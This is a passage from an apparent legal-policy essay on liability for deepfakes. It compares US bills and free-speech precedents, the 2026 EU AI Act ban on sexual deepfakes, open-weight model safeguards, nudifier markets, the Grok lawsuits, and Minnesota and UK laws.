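Platforms have even less reason to take the risk. Under the 2026 bill, a platform that follows all the required removal procedures owes at most $25,000 per work if a court finds it liable, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. One that doesn't could owe up to $750,000. A platform loses almost nothing by taking down a lawful parody. FIRE calls this a "digital heckler's veto" because one complaint can be enough to remove a video. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also predicts excessive removals.

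The sponsors responded by adding a counter-notice, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. Earlier drafts had no formal way to do this, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). But the Free Speech Coalition, the adult-entertainment industry's trade association, points out that the counter-notice needs a notarised, handwritten signature, while copyright law accepts an electronic one. The need to visit a notary will probably deter people from contesting the removal of political jokes.

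FIRE considers the words "primarily designed" vague enough to catch open-source developers and small companies whose models "sometimes output a voice or face that resembles a real person". This is the weakest part of its critique, because a model that sometimes produces a resemblance is not, on any natural reading, primarily designed to do so. A start-up might still have to pay lawyers to establish that, a real but modest cost compared with what FLI proposed.

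The objection is much stronger against FLI's "without extraordinary effort" wording. Almost every capable image generator can produce a realistic picture of a well-known politician unless its developer prevents it. When the developer receives a request, it can't tell whether the user wants a parody, an illustration for a news story or a fraud. Lawful pictures earn the developer very little and unlawful ones could ruin it, so it would be sensible to refuse all pictures of real people. A negligence test would create some of the same pressure, but a developer could at least argue that allowing obvious satire was reasonable.

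FIRE also argues that existing law is enough, since fraud and defamation are already unlawful and most states let people control commercial uses of their likeness. Those laws do little for the New Jersey girls, because nobody used their pictures in an advertisement and a nude that everyone knows is fake may not deceive anyone. Other civil-liberties groups accept that existing law leaves a gap. Fight for the Future, for example, supports the DEFIANCE Act because it considers the bill specific enough to protect online speech.

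### Fictional children

The open letter's demand to criminalise sexual deepfakes of fictional children conflicts with the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In that case, brought by the same trade association, the Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appear to show a minor. The Court had earlier allowed bans on child pornography because making it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft*, it held that an image produced without any child records no crime and creates no victim. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers and would make it harder to prosecute people for images of real children, but the Court found neither reason sufficient.

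A narrower version of the demand could survive a free-speech challenge. Congress can still ban obscene material, which depends on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, and in 2003 it passed a law on obscene images of fictional minors. The Court also did not strike down the part of the statute on altered pictures of identifiable children, observing that these affect the interests of real children. *Ashcroft* is therefore little help to someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate, but it is an obstacle to the letter's blanket wording and to any duty on developers to prevent all the images it covers.

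### The reply from copyright, defamation and parody

Miotti and Wasil answer the free-speech objection by pointing to copyright, defamation and parody law, where courts already balance expression against harm to others. This rebuts the claim that any restriction on deepfakes is unconstitutional. State supreme courts in Vermont and Illinois have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. But these precedents mostly concern the person who speaks or publishes, so they give much less support for holding the maker of the tool liable.

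Defamation law requires different levels of fault depending on the victim. Since 1964 public officials have had to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private individuals can generally recover their actual losses by proving negligence. If courts treated deepfakes the same way, FLI's "should have known" standard might be acceptable when the victim is a schoolgirl but not when the victim is President Biden. It would also be odd if ElevenLabs could be held liable on less proof of fault than the consultant who wrote the script.

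Parody poses a practical difficulty for developers. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude fake advertisement about a well-known preacher because readers could not reasonably take it as fact. The "reasonable person" test in ControlAI's original definition is similar. But whether a picture is a parody often depends on its caption and where it appears, and the user chooses both after the developer's involvement has ended.

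Copyright does have rules for toolmakers, and they favour developers. In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied films. The Court held that selling the recorder was lawful because it was capable of substantial legitimate uses. In *Grokster* (2005), it added that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. These rules resemble the "primarily designed" test in the NO FAKES Act. They are hard to reconcile with FLI's alternative, because anyone could copy a film on a Betamax without extraordinary effort.

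A better argument for the campaign is based on harm. *Destined to Deceive*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, proposes regulating political deepfakes according to whether their harm is foreseeable. It cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish a man merely for lying about a medal, but the opinions left room for laws against lies that do specific damage. The foreseeability test works well for someone who releases a fake recording on the eve of an election. For the developer of a popular model, it has the same problem as "likely to be used" in section 3A, unless liability also depends on what precautions were reasonable.

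The closest precedent for the developer's position may be *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers guilty of possessing obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Obscene books had no constitutional protection, but a bookseller facing that rule would stock only what he had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. A developer under FLI's NO FAKES amendment would be in much the same position. *Smith* did not settle what degree of fault would be enough, so the negligence clause FLI wrote for the Morelle bill has a better chance in court, particularly since it covers only intimate images.

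## The EU prohibition of 2026 and the open-source objection

The EU has gone further than Congress. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes, and the prohibition can apply to a general-purpose system even if its maker never wanted it used that way.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted the prohibition. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), users around New Year 2026 had Grok make pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down, and Musk promoted the trend. A court order quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026) cites a study of an image-editing tool on a social media site that produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. The order doesn't name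 the site, but the figures match an estimate for Grok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The EU was already revising its AI Act, mainly to simplify the rules and postpone some of them. In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, noted that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to add a ban on sexual deepfakes. Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. That vote also covered the postponements, so it is a poor measure of support for the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, with leading the push for the ban. Neither the law nor Parliament's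 press release mentions the Ban Deepfakes campaign.

### What the law prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM. It applies even without an identifiable victim, and its definition comes from a 2011 directive that includes realistic images of children who don't exist. The open letter's demand about fictional children therefore has more legal support in the EU than it would in the US after *Ashcroft*.

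Under a new paragraph 1a, providers (the EU's term for whoever places a system on the market) break the law in only two cases. One is when the system is intended to produce the prohibited material, as a nudifier is. Under the AI Act, advertising as well as technical documents determine what a system is intended for, so a disclaimer in the small print doesn't exempt a site that promises to undress anyone.

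A provider whose system has no such purpose also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the prohibited material out of it "without requiring significant technical modification" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. FLI's "without extraordinary effort" test would have made even a developer with excellent filters liable once a teenager got past them. Under the EU rule, that developer probably complies if it fixes the gap once it learns of it, but probably not if it ignores reports.

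Recital 12 explains which safeguards count as adequate. (Recitals set out the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they can't override its articles.) The recital suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. "Sufficiently reduce" is a more forgiving standard than the article's "reliably prevent", so a provider whose filters stop 99 percent of attempts might meet the recital's standard but not the article's.

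The ban would not cover many of the pictures that prompted it. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexually explicit activity. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so the ban may cover some swimwear pictures, but it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture made without consent.

The prohibition also misses most of the people who make deepfakes at home. It bars deployers, the EU's term for users, from using a system to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If the New Jersey case happened in France, the app's provider could be breaking the AI Act, but only other laws would apply to the boys. The US Take It Down Act does roughly the opposite, in that it can apply to individuals like the boys but generally not to the app's provider.

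### How it compares with the campaign's demands

The safeguards test is close to what Miotti and Wasil wanted from developers and app providers, including its attention to how easily users can get around a safeguard. But the ban covers a much narrower range of content, which would exclude the Biden robocall and the Sunak investment videos, and it places no duty on compute providers.

The EU's definition is better than ControlAI's original one in that it closes the loophole for labelled fakes. A picture must be realistic, but nobody has to mistake it for real. Under Recital 12, the person's face, voice or body must appear credible, even if the scene is not.

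The ban's narrow subject also makes the free-speech objection easier to answer. Recital 14 accepts that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but defends it as "closely tailored", because it concerns only realistic, non-consensual intimate material and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of systems with other purposes. The ban has no general exception for satire, so it covers a realistic fake nude of a prime minister even if the joke is obvious, though it doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A cautious developer can comply by blocking requests to undress real people, while still letting users show clothed politicians in ridiculous situations. FLI's broader wording would have given the developer a reason to block those pictures too.

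Regulators enforce the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures. A nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business unless the authorities also shut it down. Victims receive none of this money. They keep any rights to sue that they have under national law, but the ban doesn't give them the right to sue that the campaign wanted.

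One problem behind Miotti and Wasil's "must show" rule is that the company holds the evidence, and public enforcement does deal with that. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies, can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and order it to keep its data. A regulator with these powers needs a reversed burden of proof less than a private victim does.

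### The first days of enforcement

The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most independent nudifiers, and some of these authorities are very new, such as Ireland's, which was five months old when the ban began.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, did the research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Only one, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

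Although a single afternoon is too short to test enforcement, it is a fair test of voluntary compliance because the law had been public since July and the operators had more than four months to add safeguards or leave the market.

The Commission also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, asking how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. These companies control major app stores and social networks where nudifiers can find customers. The requests apply the supply-chain idea to a part of the chain that the campaign's texts hardly discuss, and this approach may work faster than pursuing operators whose location is unknown.

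### The open-source objection

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it once people download it, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards. Critics of developer liability therefore argue that it would punish open developers for acts they can't see or stop, and that the only safe response would be to publish nothing.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the EU ban but wanted to avoid that result. They argued that every safeguard can be circumvented, and that a system should stay legal if bypassing its safeguards takes considerable effort. If a third party builds an app on someone else's model and removes the safeguards, they would hold the third party responsible and treat the new app as the prohibited system.

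Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including staff of the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, make a related argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They accept that developers of open models can't withdraw them or monitor their use, but argue that policy should depend on marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools. Face-swapping programs have been free for years, so another open model may add little to the harm from fake nudes, but one that makes far more convincing pictures from a single photo may add a lot.

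Miotti and Wasil treat the same lack of control as a reason not to release the model. Their reply is convincing when a developer publishes a model with no safeguards, since the developer could have foreseen the result and prevented some of it, but less so when someone has spent weeks retraining a carefully built model to produce what its developer had excluded.

AlgorithmWatch's solution would make the person who strips the safeguards liable, which is fairer to the developer. But that person may be anonymous or abroad, which may leave the victim with nobody to pursue. The same difficulty led the campaign to target suppliers.

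The EU compromise depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code that switches on a filter surely doesn't, while retraining a model on thousands of new images probably does. Many cases will fall in between, such as adding a small ready-made file that teaches the model to draw nudes. Open developers would be safer building protection into the model itself, for example by removing sexual images from the training data, than relying on a filter that users can switch off. Recital 12 also allows regulators to consider how a developer distributes its system, "such as open-source releases", when they decide what corrections are reasonable. A developer can't patch copies on other people's computers, but it could warn users and fix the next version.

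It is also unclear whether the ban covers models published on their own. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The ban therefore covers a company that turns a model's files into an app, but may not cover someone who uploads only the files. Open-source apps are covered too, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. If regulators decide that the ban excludes models published on their own, the developers of those models will be much freer than Miotti and Wasil wanted.

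### Whether the rules reach the tools abusers use

Rules about safeguards depend on there being a company that might install them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes a market without such a company. Independent programmers publish face-swapping models, other people build nudifiers on top of them, and customers with no technical skill upload a photo and get a fake within minutes. The paper counts over 200 such tools and more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. It also reports that the creators of DeepFaceLab, which Miotti and Wasil named as a developer, built a large deepfake pornography site to encourage use of the program.

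The paper compares this market with 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Much of that guidance suits large companies whose models respond to written prompts. A keyword filter can block a request for a nude picture of a named actress, but it doesn't work on a nudifier, where the user's only input is a photograph. Testing whether hostile prompts can trick a model into making such images is also pointless when the product openly offers to make them.

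Ding and Suresh wrote before the EU ban, and their criticism applies to only part of it. Recital 12's list of safeguards is geared to companies, as the American guidance is. But a tool intended for making fake nudes is illegal under paragraph 1a whatever its filters, which answers the legal side of their objection. FaceSwap is a harder case because, according to the paper, it has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier. Its purpose may therefore be innocent even though its safeguards are plainly inadequate. It is uncertain whether the EU could act against it, because placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A hobbyist who posts code may not meet that condition.

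The nine sites still online suggest that the main difficulty with nudifiers is finding the operators and cutting off their business. Ding and Suresh name several companies that support this market. GitHub hosts the code, Google lists the tools in its search results, and Mastercard and Visa process payments. Payment companies can make selling access to a nudifier much less profitable, though they can't remove the program from the internet. None of the campaign's three texts imposes a duty on them.

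### Product liability and the Grok lawsuits

In the US, victims may not need a new statute to sue developers. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes using product liability law, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. A product has a design defect if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Under this proposal, an AI tool would be defective if people could use it to create sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and without leaving a trace.

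A company could avoid liability by making such pictures traceable to the user, or by keeping identifiable people out of sexual output. One suggestion is to allow sexual images only from written prompts, not uploaded photos. That would protect a schoolgirl whose face is not in the model's training data, but not an actress whose face appears there often. A company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable even if a victim was still harmed, so in practice the proposal is close to a negligence standard.

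Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, like Carpenter, compare the tool to a gun. Whoever leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable when a child shoots somebody. The comparison works well for a nudifier marketed to teenagers, but less well for a general image generator with good filters.

The article's product liability theory faces several obstacles. US courts haven't settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as one in 2025. Product liability also rarely compensates emotional harm without a physical injury, and emotional harm is the main injury in deepfake cases. The article argues that courts impose this limit to avoid an endless line of claimants, whereas a deepfake has a clearly defined victim. It acknowledges that political deepfakes are harder to address, because harm to democracy has no single victim and political speech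 has strong constitutional protection.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. According to the article's abstract, AI companies have no such protection, but a footnote on open-source code lists Section 230 among the likely challenges. The footnote is more realistic, because a company will argue that the user supplied the photo and the request. The victim will answer that the company's model made the picture, and that the law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the content. The victim seems to have the better argument when a service generates the image itself, though that argument is weaker against a developer that only published a model for others to run.

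The article suggests two ways to treat open-source code. The law could exempt the original developer and hold liable whoever changed the code, or it could accept a licence that forbids removing the safeguards as proof of reasonable care. The licence is weak protection, because a person willing to make illegal pictures is unlikely to worry about breaching it. FaceSwap's policy shows that a written prohibition achieves little when nothing in the software enforces it.

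The lawsuits over Grok may test some of this. Women whom users depicted in sexual situations are suing xAI in a proposed class action in California. A federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), and the women can sue under pseudonyms (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Both rulings are procedural and do not address product liability or Section 230. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reused abusive output to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If the plaintiffs prove that, xAI will find it hard to present Grok as a neutral tool. xAI has also sued one of Grok's users, which fits the view that responsibility lies with the end user.

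Minnesota has gone further than the federal bills. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexual imagery, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment, with the Trump administration's support. Klasfeld reports that in September the judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge left the constitutional question for later, so the decision is not yet a precedent for supplier liability.

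### The UK's offences for AI tools

The UK chose criminal law. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In November 2025 ministers also proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations legally test whether models can generate CSAM. A month later they announced a ban on creating or supplying nudifiers.

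Like section 7 of the Fraud Act, the CSAM offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. It can apply to a person who retrains an open-weight model on abuse images and passes it on, even before anyone uses it. This is the person AlgorithmWatch would hold responsible. The developer of the original general-purpose model commits no offence under it, however careless the model's safeguards were.
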